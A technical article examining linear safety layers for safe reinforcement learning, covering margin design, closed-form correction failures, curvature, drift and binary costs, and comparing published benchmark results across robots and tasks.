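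Assuming that the errors are normally distributed is also optimistic. If a designer knows only that they have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of an error exceeding $k\sigma$ could be as high as $1/(1+k^2)$. At 4σ that is 5.9 per cent per step, compared with 0.003 per cent for a normal distribution. A consistent bias also reduces the margin. If the model predicts 1σ too low on hot days, a 4σ margin protects the hall only as well as a 3σ margin would without the bias.

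### The price of a wide margin

In the server hall, a margin of 4σ halves the largest allowed cut in fan speed from 16 points to 8, and a margin of 8σ would rule out any cut. This restriction applies on every corrected step, including the great majority on which the model's error is small. A more accurate model needs a smaller margin for the same protection. If σ were 0.05 °C instead of 0.1 °C, a 4σ margin would allow a cut of 12 points.

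A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the states where the model is least accurate, so it is wider than necessary elsewhere. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore replaces the fixed threshold with one that adapts to the model's errors.

Some errors make a controller too cautious even without a margin. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests this on a planner, a program that searches for a whole sequence of actions. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 was added to the true distances, the planner avoided safe areas and stopped short of the goal. In another test the distances were exact, but the planner's model of motion had an 80 per cent error in speed. The planned path looked safe, but the path taken broke the constraints in three of five runs. An error in the sensitivities of a linear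 safety layer resembles the speed error, since both cause wrong predictions of an action's effect.

### Failures with an exact linear model

The closed-form correction can fail even when the linear model has no error. Dalal and colleagues assume that only one constraint is active at a time and that some action satisfies all the constraints. Their quadratic program also omits the limits on the action, although each of the spaceship's two thrusts had to stay between −1 and 1.

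When two constraints are active, as in a corner, the layer corrects for only one of them. Suppose a ball is at (0.85, 0.85), the layer's limit is 0.90 in each direction, and one unit of action moves the ball by 0.1. The policy proposes (1, 1), which would take the ball to (0.95, 0.95). Both constraints have a multiplier of 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, but the layer applies only one correction and outputs (0.5, 1), which takes the ball to (0.90, 0.95). The correct action is (0.5, 0.5). In the Ball tasks the walls were at 1, so a position of 0.95 would have been inside the margin and would not have counted as a violation. This may be one reason the team saw no trouble near corners.

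Limits on the action can cause a different failure, because clipping a corrected action to its allowed range can push the signal back over the limit. With the same sensitivities, (0.2, 0.1), the same proposed action, (1.0, 0.5), and the same limit, 0.90, but a signal now at 1.20, the prediction is 1.45. The multiplier is 0.55 / 0.05 = 11, and the formula gives (−1.2, −0.6). The equipment can't carry out −1.2, and clipping it to −1 gives (−1, −0.6), for which the prediction is 1.20 − 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.94, which is over the limit. The action (−1, −1) would have given exactly 0.90, but clipping reduces the correction to the first component without increasing the correction to the second to compensate.

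If the signal is at 1.25, even (−1, −1) only brings it down to 0.95, so no available action satisfies the constraint. A disturbance can push the signal this high, or earlier underestimates can let it drift up over several steps. The layer can then only make the violation smaller, and the clipped formula doesn't make it as small as possible, since it gives (−1, −0.7) and a prediction of 0.98.

### Layers for several constraints

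Adding the action limits to the quadratic program as constraints solves the clipping problem, and a numerical solver can easily handle several active constraints. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) describes the exact solution for a linear system as a set of linear formulas, one for each region of states where the same constraints are active. The one-constraint formula is correct in only some of these regions.

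*Design and Experimental Validation of Closed-Form CBF-Based Safe Control for Stewart Platform* (2025) derives a closed form that handles several position and velocity limits at once for a motion platform with known dynamics. The formula is an inner approximation of the quadratic program, so it allows only acceptable actions but may exclude some of them. It requires conditions that prevent division by zero.

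None of this helps when no action is acceptable. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues deal with that case by letting the layer exceed a limit at a price:

$$\min_{a,\,\varepsilon} \|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \rho \sum_i \varepsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i + \varepsilon_i, \quad \varepsilon_i \ge 0.$$

The slack $\varepsilon_i$ is the amount by which the prediction may exceed limit $i$, and $\rho$ is the penalty per unit of slack. This problem always has a solution. When the signal is 1.25 and the action limits are included, a large enough $\rho$ gives (−1, −1), the best action available.

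If $\rho$ is larger than every multiplier in the original problem, the softened layer gives the same answer as the strict one whenever an acceptable action exists. If $\rho$ is smaller, the softened layer can choose an action predicted to exceed the limit even when an acceptable one exists. In the example with the signal at 0.80, the multiplier is 6, twice the earlier value because the squared distance no longer has a factor of one half. With $\rho = 4$, the layer chooses (0.6, 0.3), with a prediction of 0.95, although (0.4, 0.2) would have met the limit. The team avoided this by setting $\rho$ to 1,000.

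A penalty on the square of the slack, by contrast, adds a term to the denominator of the closed form, like the one Ju and colleagues use. The corrected action then always slightly exceeds the limit, however large the penalty's weight.

Sheebaelhamd's team compared strict and softened layers under unsafe starts and under random disturbances, over 8,000 training episodes repeated with 10 random seeds.

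| Condition | Layer | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe start | none | 174,267 | 1,387 | −94 |
| Unsafe start | strict | 27,210 | 137 | −84 |
| Unsafe start | softened | 3,977 | 53 | −136 |
| Disturbances | none | 194,844 | 1,500 | −92 |
| Disturbances | strict | 112,190 | 678 | −90 |
| Disturbances | softened | 3,899 | 41 | −87 |

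In 21 per cent of episodes with unsafe starts and 57 per cent of those with disturbances, the strict layer at times faced a problem with no solution and could not correct the proposed actions. The softened layer cut collisions in training by about 98 per cent in both conditions, compared with no layer. The paper concludes that the layers don't hurt the agents' ability to reach their targets, but with unsafe starts, agents using the softened layer earned clearly less reward than the others, even though the reward penalizes collisions. These agents may have spent more time moving apart.

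The softened layer does not guarantee zero violations, and some of the remaining collisions may have come from the training procedure. The published algorithm adds exploration noise after the layer corrects an action, so during training the agents did not carry out exactly the actions the layer had checked. Without a margin, even a little noise can push a corrected action over the limit.

*FAITH* (2026) replaces the solver with a second neural network, which outputs the change to the proposed action. The method clips the result to the action limits and trains the network with a penalty for any violation of the learned constraint, including a margin. Because training includes this clipping, the network can learn to make a larger change in one direction when the other has reached its limit. The method also still returns an action when none is acceptable. But the network only approximates the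 projection, so its error adds to that of the cost model, and the method's guarantee holds only "up to learning errors".

### What published guarantees assume

In their 2023 survey, Zhao and colleagues list the assumption behind each published safety guarantee. The table below covers the surveyed methods that check and correct individual actions or plans and have a guarantee.

| Method | How it judges an action or plan | What the guarantee assumes |
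|---|---|---|
| Linear safety layer of Dalal's team | Learned linear cost model | Cost is linear in the action |
| Reachability-based trajectory safeguard | Computes in advance where each plan could take the robot | The equations of motion are known |
| Hamilton–Jacobi safety framework | Calculates from the dynamics which states are still safe | The equations of motion are known |
| ShieldNN | Safety network designed for one type of vehicle | The vehicle follows a simple steering model |
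| Implicit safe set algorithm | Simulates the action one step ahead | The simulator matches the plant |
| RL-CBF | Known equations plus a learned correction | The equations are right, and so is the learned part's estimate of its own uncertainty |
| MIND | Neural network model of the dynamics | The network matches the dynamics exactly |
| Uncertainty-aware implicit safe set algorithm | Learned model that estimates its own uncertainty | The dynamics change at a bounded rate |

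The methods with learned models don't need known equations, but the uncertainty-aware algorithm needs training data from a grid that covers the whole state space. With 10 points along each dimension, a six-dimensional state space requires a million points.

According to the survey, other layers have no safety guarantee. The Unrolling Safety Layer would need a perfect cost model to provide one. Recovery RL hands control to a learned backup policy when a safety critic predicts danger, but nothing ensures that the critic detects every dangerous action. The survey reports that, even without a guarantee, the Unrolling Safety Layer reached zero violations on several difficult benchmarks once training had finished.

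The linear layer needs more than the one assumption the survey's table lists for it, that the cost is linear in the action. In the example where the signal reached 0.92, the cost was perfectly linear but the fitted sensitivities were wrong. The survey requires a perfect fit from MIND, and the linear layer needs one just as much, or at least a margin larger than its error. Zhao and colleagues also write in the survey that the closed form relies on linearized dynamics and a flat boundary between safe and unsafe actions, and that most real systems have neither.

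## When cost is not linear in the action

A linear safety layer assumes that cost is linear in the action, which fails if doubling the fan speed doesn't double the cooling. It also assumes that actions with lower predicted cost cause fewer violations, but an action with half the predicted cost may cause just as many. The two failures have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Curvature

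For a fixed state, Taylor's theorem splits the next value of a signal into four parts:

$$c(s,a) = c(s) + \big[c(s,0) - c(s)\big] + g^\top a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^\top H a.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the current reading, the bracket is the drift, $g$ is the slope at zero action, and $H$ holds the second derivatives at some point between zero and $a$. The model of Dalal and colleagues keeps the current reading and the slope term but omits the drift and the second-order term. If the curvature is at most $M$ in every direction, the second-order term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}M\|a\|^2$. This bound grows with the square of the action's size, so it is a hundred times smaller for an action ten times smaller.

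Suppose an action changes a signal by $0.2a + 0.3a^2$, and the training actions are uniform between −1 and 1. The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a\,(0.2a + 0.3a^2)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]} = 0.2 + 0.3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^3]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]} = 0.2,$$

because positive and negative values of $a^3$ cancel. The curved part has no effect on the fitted slope, however much data the designer collects. With the signal at 0.7, the model and the true system give these results:

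| Action | Predicted signal | True signal |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

If the limit is 0.9, the layer passes $a = 1$ unchanged even though the true signal is 1.2. The largest action that meets the limit is about 0.55.

Curvature can also make a correction raise the signal it was meant to lower. Suppose the signal is already at 1.1 and the policy proposes an action of zero, which would leave it there. The layer instead sends −1, which it predicts will lower the signal to 0.9, but the signal rises to 1.2.

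The direction of the curve matters as much as its size. If the true change were $0.2a - 0.3a^2$, the model would overestimate the signal and the layer would be too cautious. Linear estimates of distance can err in either direction. When a robot drives past a round post, the estimate of its distance from the post is too low, which is a safe error. When the robot drives along the inside of a round pen, the wall curves towards it and the estimate is too high.

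Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, bound this kind of error over one time step. Their safety function $\phi$ is positive in unsafe states, and they replace it by a straight line at the current state. The error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, M_f^2\, M_\phi\, (dt)^2,$$

where $M_f$ is the largest rate at which the state can change, $M_\phi$ is the largest curvature of $\phi$, and $dt$ is the length of the step. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second along the wall of a pen with a radius of 1 metre, a step of 0.1 seconds gives about ½ × 4 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 metres. Halving the step reduces this to 0.005 metres. There are then twice as many steps, but the total error over a given time still halves.

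Hu and colleagues subtract the bound from the limit as a margin, and note that earlier work usually ignored the error. The bound covers only the curvature of the safety function. The network that predicts the robot's motion is also nonlinear in the action, so they compute upper and lower bounds on its output and plan for the worst case between them. In a simulated test, a wheeled robot hit an obstacle when the constraint ignored the looseness of these bounds, but not when it used the worst case. Neither margin covers differences between the network and the real robot, a problem they leave to future work.

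### Drift

Dalal et al.'s model always predicts that a zero action leaves the safety signal unchanged. Suppose a vehicle is 0.10 from a wall and must stay at least 0.05 away. It is approaching at 0.6 per second, and the layer acts every 0.1 seconds. If the policy proposes zero action, the vehicle moves 0.06 closer and ends the step 0.04 from the wall, which is too close. The layer doesn't intervene because the model predicts a distance of 0.10.

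The lost step can make a collision unavoidable. Stopping from speed $v$ within a distance $d$ takes a deceleration of $v^2/2d$, which is 1.8 at a distance of 0.10 and 4.5 at 0.04. A vehicle that can brake at 2 units per second squared could stop before the wall if it started braking at the start of the step, but not if it waited until the end.

Training can't supply the missing drift term, because the model has no parameter for it. If the training actions are random and average zero, the drift remains as unexplained error and the fitted slope is still correct. Logs from a careful driver can give the wrong slope. Suppose the driver always brakes at 2 in this state. Drift reduces the distance by 0.06 and braking increases it by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, for a net change of −0.05. The only slope that fits is −0.025 per unit of braking, but the true value is +0.005. A layer trained on these logs would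 predict that braking brings the wall closer, and would correct in the wrong direction.

Control engineers usually write the dynamics with a state-only term, as $s' = f(s) + g(s)a$ or the continuous-time equivalent. *Safe reinforcement learning control for continuous-time nonlinear systems without a backup controller* (2022), for example, uses this form and names $f$ the drift dynamics. A learned layer can have the same term at almost no cost. The network outputs one more number, $b(s)$, and the prediction becomes $c(s) + b(s) + g(s)^\top a$. This is still linear in the action, so the closed form survives with $b$ in the numerator:

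$$\lambda = \left[\frac{c(s) + b(s) + g^\top a_{\text{prop}} - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+.$$

With an accurate $b$, the layer would brake the vehicle at 2, and the vehicle would end the step exactly 0.05 from the wall. The extra term can also account for some of the curvature. In the example with a change of $0.2a + 0.3a^2$, least squares gives $b = 0.1$ and leaves the slope at 0.2. The layer then reduces the action from 1 to 0.5, and the true signal is 0.875, which is within the limit.

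RL-CBF, one of the methods in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, also uses this form. Its learned correction depends only on the state, so it can repair a wrong drift but not a wrong sensitivity to the action. RL-CBF also restricts how quickly the system may approach the limit. If $h$ is the remaining clearance, the corrected action must satisfy

$$h(s') \ge (1 - \eta)\, h(s),$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the vehicle may use up at most a tenth of its clearance in one step. At 0.6 per second it covers 0.06 per step, so the layer begins to brake when the clearance falls below 0.6, while gentle braking is still enough.

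The missing term did no visible harm in the 2018 experiments. In the Ball tasks, a zero action means almost no movement, so there is little drift to predict. The spaceship does drift, but the margin compensated for the model's error. Once the ship was less than 0.05 from a wall, the model predicted a violation even at zero action, and the layer pushed the ship away. The margin therefore worked as a stopping distance. A vehicle that decelerates at 2 can stop within 0.05 from a speed of at most √(2 × 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.45, or somewhat less if it is already partway through the margin when the layer reacts. At a speed of 0.6, it needs a distance of 0.09 to stop, so it hits the wall.

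The margin was meant to allow for inertia, which the model leaves out. The absence of violations is therefore evidence for the model and the margin together, and only at the speeds the ship reached. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a ship moving twice as fast would have needed a margin four times as wide.

### An obstacle with a way past on both sides

Suppose a car is heading straight for a post, and the action is a steering angle from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The signal measures closeness to the post and changes by $0.3 - 0.4a^2$, so steering either way helps equally. If the signal is at 0.7 and the limit is 0.9, driving straight raises the signal to 1.0, which is over the limit. Steering by at least 0.5 in either direction is safe.

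When training actions are spread evenly over left and right, the fitted slope is zero because left and right turns cancel out. Without a drift term, the model then predicts 0.7 for every action, and the layer lets the car hit the post. Adding this state-only term raises the prediction to 0.87, which is still within the limit. If the signal started at 0.75, the prediction would be 0.92, above the limit. But the prediction would be the same for every steering angle, so it would give the layer no direction for a correction, and the closed form would divide by zero.

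More data can't fix this, because a single linear constraint allows every action on one side of a boundary, while the safe actions here form two separate ranges. Steering at −0.8 or 0.8 is safe, but steering at their average, 0, causes a collision.

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, give a similar example with speed instead of steering. A car joining a road can drive slowly and let the traffic pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but anything in between causes a crash. They also show that a tiny change in the learned constraint can cause a large change in behavior. Suppose the available actions are those from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, larger actions earn more reward, and the learned constraint sets an upper limit on the action. If the estimated limit falls from just above 2/3 to just below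 it, the best permitted action drops from about 2/3 to 1/3.

A fitted slope is rarely exactly zero, but dividing the predicted excess by a slope near zero gives a very large correction. In the case where the layer detected the danger, the excess was about 0.017. If noise in the data produces a slope of 0.01, the formula gives a steering change of −1.7, beyond full left. If noise produces a slope of −0.01, the change is +1.7. Clipped to the steering range, either correction would take the car past the post. But because the slope's sign comes from noise, it may flip a few steps later when the state has changed slightly, making the car swing from one side to the other.

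Small slopes also arise without any symmetry. Braking by one unit for 0.1 seconds changes the vehicle's distance from the wall by only 0.005, because a force has to change the speed before it changes the position. An error of 0.004 hardly matters in a slope of 1. In a slope of 0.005, the same error can make the correction five times too large, and an error slightly larger than 0.005 can reverse it. Shorter time steps increase the problem because the slope shrinks with the square of the step, falling to 0.00125 at 0.05 seconds.

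Inertia is less of a problem when the safety signal includes rates of change as well as the original quantity, because the action then affects the signal directly. Hu and colleagues use a safety function of this kind. For the vehicle, the designer could require the distance minus 0.3 times the approach speed to stay above 0.05. One unit of braking raises this combined signal by 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.035, seven times its effect on the distance alone. If the model includes drift, the layer would start braking at a distance of 0.29 when the approach speed is 0.6 per second, and would never need more than about 1.7 units.

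That doesn't help with the post, where the layer has to choose a side. One way to choose is to take the slope at the proposed action instead of at zero, as Ju and colleagues do with their learned score. If the policy proposes steering 0.2 to the right, the slope there is −0.16, so the layer corrects further right, to 0.73, which is safe. The layer gets stuck only when the proposal is exactly zero, but proposals close to zero still produce huge corrections. The implicit safe set algorithm, also in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't use slopes. It searches outward from the proposed action in several directions and checks candidates in a simulator, so it can find a way past on either side if the simulator is accurate.

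A designer can also leave the choice of safe actions to a separate component. In the merging experiment by Roknilamouki and colleagues, a trained collision-avoidance module removed the actions that would cause a crash, so the learner had to satisfy only the lane-keeping constraint, which it never violated. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about learning to avoid the other cars.

### Binary costs and contact

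When the cost is a measured signal, the number of violations is a step function of it. If the limit is 27 °C, a hall at 27.1 °C and a hall at 29 °C each count as one violation, and reducing an overshoot from 2 °C to 1 °C removes none. A linear layer can handle this step because the designer sets the limit, and the model only has to predict the temperature.

With a binary cost, the model has to fit a function that contains a step. Suppose a robot can move forward by any amount from 0 to 1, and the cost is 1 if it enters a hazard and 0 otherwise. The table gives the least-squares line through zero for two hazard positions, with training actions drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and shows what happens when the layer halves the action.

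| Hazard begins at | Fitted slope | Predicted cost at 1, then at 0.5 | True cost at 1, then at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.54, then 0.27 | 1, then 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.26, then 0.63 | 1, then 1 |

Halving the predicted cost removes the violation in the first case but has no effect in the second. The predictions also aren't probabilities, since one of them is 1.26.

The limit is now hard to choose. *SafeRL-Kit* sets it at 0.02 for its linear layer. With the hazard at 0.8, that would allow moves of up to 0.04 and forbid about 95 per cent of the safe moves. A limit of 0.5 would allow moves of up to 0.93, including many that enter the hazard. The right limit is 0.43 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so no single limit is right for every state.

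Binary costs also make drift harder to detect. SafeRL-Kit and *GUARD* start the prediction from the cost of the previous step, whereas Dalal's team start from a sensor reading. A distance reading shows when a wall is near, but a binary cost is 0 in every safe state, however close the hazard is. Some of GUARD's hazards are "ghosts", which move slowly towards the robot and cause a cost when they reach it. If the cost is binary and the robot stands still, the linear model predicts a cost of zero until a ghost arrives. At the next step the prediction starts from 1, and the layer suddenly requires a large correction.

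A cost based on contact force is also nonlinear in the action. The force on a robot's gripper is zero until it touches something, and then rises steeply. Before contact, the slope of the force with respect to the action is zero, so the layer's linear model does not predict the rise. The slope jumps at contact, and the Taylor bound no longer applies because it assumes finite curvature. A walking robot makes and breaks contact with the ground at every step, which is one plausible reason GUARD found the linear approximation less accurate for its four-legged robot than for a drone or a three-joint arm.

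The simplest remedy is to predict a continuous quantity that changes before the violation, such as the distance to the hazard. The 2018 experiments did this, but it isn't always possible. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may release a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. A camera might estimate the height of the glass above the table, but stability has no obvious corresponding distance.

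If only a binary label is available, the designer can fit a probability instead of a line. A logistic model sets the chance of a violation to

$$p(s,a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b(s) + g(s)^\top a)}}.$$

If a logistic model predicts the probability $p$ of a violation, the condition $p \le \varepsilon$ is equivalent to $b(s) + g(s)^\top a \le \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$. This is still linear in the action, so the layer can keep its closed-form correction. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the right-hand side is about −3.9. Unlike a straight line, the logistic curve can be steep around the edge of the hazard and nearly flat elsewhere. However, the model can represent only one edge in each state, so it does not work for a post that the agent can pass on either side. The training data must also contain some violations.

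### The case for a linear model

Dalal and colleagues defend their model by arguing that linear approximations of nonlinear physical systems are accurate and widely accepted, for example in aircraft design. Their aircraft citation is a study of the nonlinear flight of hovering model insects, so it does not fully support the claim. The claim is still reasonable for smooth systems and small actions. The sensitivities can also vary freely between states, so the model has to be linear only across the actions available in a single state.

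Many machines come close to that. In a robot arm or a vehicle, acceleration is linear in the applied force or torque, so the change in speed over a short step is nearly linear too. For these machines, the missing drift is probably a worse fault than the missing curvature, and much easier to correct. In cooling, however, the heat that air carries away is proportional to the airflow times the rise in the air's temperature. If one action sets both the airflow and the temperature of the supplied air, their effects multiply, and no pair of fixed sensitivities can represent the result.

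The approximate method is also faster. Hu and colleagues compared it with an exact solver that searched the full network for the best safe action. For a network with four layers of 100 neurons, the exact solver took 226 seconds per step in a collision-avoidance task, which is too long for a robot to wait, while the fastest approximate version took 0.2 seconds. However, the approximation required more computation in advance, since the worst-case safety function took 19 hours to compute, compared with under 5 for the ordinary one.

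There are also proofs that a learned linear constraint can be safe from the first step. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the cost is $\phi(s,a)^\top \gamma$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features of the state and action and $\gamma$ is an unknown list of weights. Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, also needs one action in every state that the designer already knows to be safe. It estimates the weights from noisy measurements of the cost as it goes. If the known safe action $a_0$ has zero cost, it permits an action only when

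$$x^\top \hat\gamma + \beta\, \|x\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} \le \tau,$$

where $x$ is the part of $\phi(s,a)$ at right angles to $\phi(s,a_0)$, $\hat\gamma$ is the estimate of the weights in those directions, and $\tau$ is the limit. The algorithm can leave out the part along $\phi(s,a_0)$ because it already knows that this part costs nothing. The second term is a margin that depends on the data. The matrix $\Lambda$ records which directions the algorithm has already tried, so the margin is wide for unfamiliar actions and narrows as measurements accumulate. The constant $\beta$ makes the left-hand side an upper bound on the true cost, with high probability, at every step and in every state. At first the algorithm permits little beyond the known safe action, and the permitted set grows as it learns.

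Amani and colleagues tested the algorithm over 10,000 episodes of three steps each and saw no violations. An otherwise similar algorithm that penalized cost in the reward did exceed the limit. Larger penalties made this less frequent but also reduced the reward. The researchers built the test environments to satisfy the linearity assumption, so the result confirms the proof but doesn't show how often real costs meet that assumption.

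Requiring cost to be linear in known features is a much weaker condition than requiring it to be linear in the action, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the action. With features 1, $a$ and $a^2$, both $0.2a + 0.3a^2$ and $0.3 - 0.4a^2$ are exactly linear in the features, and least squares can recover the right weights. The layer could then represent the safe actions on both sides of the post, but the simple correction formula would no longer apply, and the designer would have to know in advance which features to include.

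The proof also bounds regret, the total reward that the algorithm loses compared with the best safe policy. This bound requires the features to be star-convex, meaning that every point on the straight line from the known safe action's features to any other action's features must also be the features of some action. The features $a$ and $a^2$ are not star-convex, because the available pairs lie on a curve and the straight lines between them leave it. The algorithm would still be safe with these features, but it might never find the best action. Amani and colleagues give a small example with two safe actions, in which the learner keeps repeating the one already known to be safe and never tries the better one.

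Roknilamouki and colleagues found an error in the regret proof. The original argument assumed that the set of permitted actions was fixed, but it depends on the data. The corrected bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$, which grows slowly as the limit $\tau$ falls. Lowering $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies this factor by about 1.7. The safety guarantee is proved separately and still holds with high probability.

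The result also extends to some sets that aren't star-convex, including the merging car's. For these sets, the algorithm starts with a period of random actions very close to the known safe one, so that small errors no longer cause large jumps in the estimated limit. The length of this period grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance in feature space between the random actions and the safe one. With five features, three steps per episode, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ (the parameter for the chance of failure), the theory requires at least 29,000 episodes, although 2,000 were enough in the merging simulation. The extension requires every small change of features around the safe action to be available, so it doesn't cover the curve of $a$ and $a^2$ either.

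## Tests of the linear layer on harder tasks

Dalal and colleagues reported no violations with their layer, but only for a ball and a spaceship moving between a few flat walls. Other groups have since tried the layer on legged robots, drones, robot arms and simulated traffic. Violations occurred on nearly every task, and some robots broke the constraint more often with the layer than without it.

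### Six tasks with a binary cost

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the linear layer with four other methods on six simulated tasks, each with a binary cost. (Their workshop paper, *SafeRL-Kit*, is an earlier version of the same work, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.) They built every method on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trained each with five random seeds. The table gives the average share of unsafe steps in test episodes after training converged.

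| Task | What makes a step unsafe | No protection | Linear layer | Feasible Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | A four-legged robot runs too fast or leaves its lane | 95.3% | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| Stabilization | A pole balanced on a cart leans too far or turns too fast | 12.9% | 7.0% | 0.02% |
| PathTracking | A quadrotor leaves its permitted area | 48.4% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Safety Gym | A small robot enters one of eight hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
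| PandaPush | A cube pushed by a robot arm hits another cube | 12.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| SafeDriving | A car hits something or leaves the road | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

Feasible Actor-Critic trains the policy itself, without a safety layer, by penalizing predicted future cost. A second network sets the size of the penalty in each state.

The linear layer removed 87 per cent of the unsafe steps on SpeedLimit but only 4 per cent on the Safety Gym task, a reduction well within the margin of error. It did worse than Feasible Actor-Critic on all six tasks. The Unrolling Safety Layer, which corrects actions using predicted long-term cost, kept the share of unsafe steps below 1 per cent on SpeedLimit, Stabilization, PathTracking, PandaPush and SafeDriving.

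The other two alternatives were less consistent. Recovery RL, which hands control to a learned backup policy, had about as many unsafe steps as the linear layer on SpeedLimit (15.1 per cent) and SafeDriving (2.8 per cent), but almost none on Stabilization. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts a single penalty weight during training, had far fewer unsafe steps than the layer on Stabilization and PathTracking, but 27.2 per cent of its steps on SpeedLimit were unsafe.

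Two of the linear layer's scores should be treated with caution. On PandaPush, the linear layer and the Lagrangian method have the same score and confidence interval, 6.28 ± 4.44, so one of them may be a copying error. On PathTracking, a second table in the paper lists 24.2 per cent for the unprotected policy, exactly half the figure above, and roughly half the earlier score for the Unrolling Safety Layer. The two tables probably count steps differently. If so, the linear layer's score would also halve by the second table's count, and its relative reduction of 61 per cent would stay the same.

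The layer was also meant to make training safe, but its results there were worse. On Stabilization, PathTracking and PandaPush, the share of unsafe steps over all of training was about the same with the layer as without it. On PathTracking, for example, it was 39.4 per cent with the layer and 42.2 per cent without.

Part of the reason is that Zhang and colleagues left the layer off for the first fifth of training, while its cost model was still learning. But if the quadrotor broke the constraint as often during that fifth as it did without the layer, that would explain only about 8 of the 39.4 percentage points. On the other three tasks, the layer did reduce the share of unsafe steps in training, from 62.6 to 8.0 per cent on SpeedLimit, from 12.8 to 5.8 on the Safety Gym task and from 6.2 to 4.0 on SafeDriving.

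The linear layer was still faster than the Unrolling Safety Layer. Choosing an action took 0.8 milliseconds with the linear layer and 2.5 with the Unrolling Safety Layer, compared with 0.5 for the policy alone.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the layer's poor scores to significant errors in its linear approximation of the cost and to its one-step correction, which does not account for later risks.

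### Nine robots on the same task

*GUARD* keeps the task fixed and changes the robot. In its Goal task, a robot moves to a series of target positions while avoiding eight hazards. The base algorithm is TRPO, another standard method, and each result is averaged over two seeds. The cost in the table is the total for an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Cost without layer | Cost with layer | Reward without layer | Reward with layer |
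|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.5 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Swimmer | 11.4 | 4.4 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Three-joint arm | 23.9 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Drone | 1.7 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Six-joint arm | 15.0 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Humanoid | 8.2 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Walker (two legs) | 9.8 | 12.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8.0 | 46.0 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

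The layer cut costs by 53 to 98 per cent for the first four robots, which have two to four numbers in each action. The other five robots have more. For these, the layer made little difference to the six-joint arm's costs, raised those of the hopper, humanoid and walker by 22 to 30 per cent, and raised the ant's nearly sixfold.

With only two seeds, an increase of 20 or 30 per cent could be due to chance. The ant's increase is much larger, and its cost also rose in other tasks, from 9.5 to 47.8 when it had to push a ball to a goal, from 10.4 to 41.2 when the hazards moved towards it, and from 6.1 to 17.0 when it had to chase moving targets.

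In a fourth task, where the robot must prevent moving targets from entering a protected circle, the layer instead reduced the ant's cost from 46.2 to 14.8. But the ant's reward also fell from 66 to −15, so it may have met fewer hazards only because it had stopped doing the task. The same doubt applies to some of the successes in the table. For example, the layer cut the three-joint arm's cost by 98 per cent but also cut its reward by 79 per cent.

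*GUARD* attributes the ant's result to highly nonlinear dynamics, which make the linear approximation of the cost less accurate. It cites a 2021 study by Zhao, He and Liu that reported a similar failure on complex tasks. That study is not fully independent support, since Zhao and Liu also worked on *GUARD*.

The Unrolling Safety Layer was far safer than the linear layer in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but in *GUARD* the linear layer had lower costs on all four of the simpler robots. On the point robot, for example, the Unrolling Safety Layer's cost was 7.0, barely below the 7.5 without any layer. One likely reason for the conflicting results is that Zhang's team also trained the policy to avoid predicted cost, while *GUARD* describes only correcting the policy's actions.

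### The effect of a zero limit

The two comparisons also had different results for the linear layer. Both include a task in which a point robot has to reach a goal among eight hazards. Zhang and colleagues found that the layer barely changed unsafe steps or reward, while in *GUARD* it halved the cost and reduced the reward by about a quarter. The tests differ in several ways, including the base algorithm, but the limit on predicted cost could explain much of the disagreement, since Zhang's team set it to 0.1 and *GUARD* set it to zero.

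Outside a hazard the previous cost is 0, so with a zero limit the constraint becomes $g^\top a \le 0$, and an action that breaks it becomes

$$a^* = a_{\text{prop}} - \frac{g^\top a_{\text{prop}}}{g^\top g}\, g.$$

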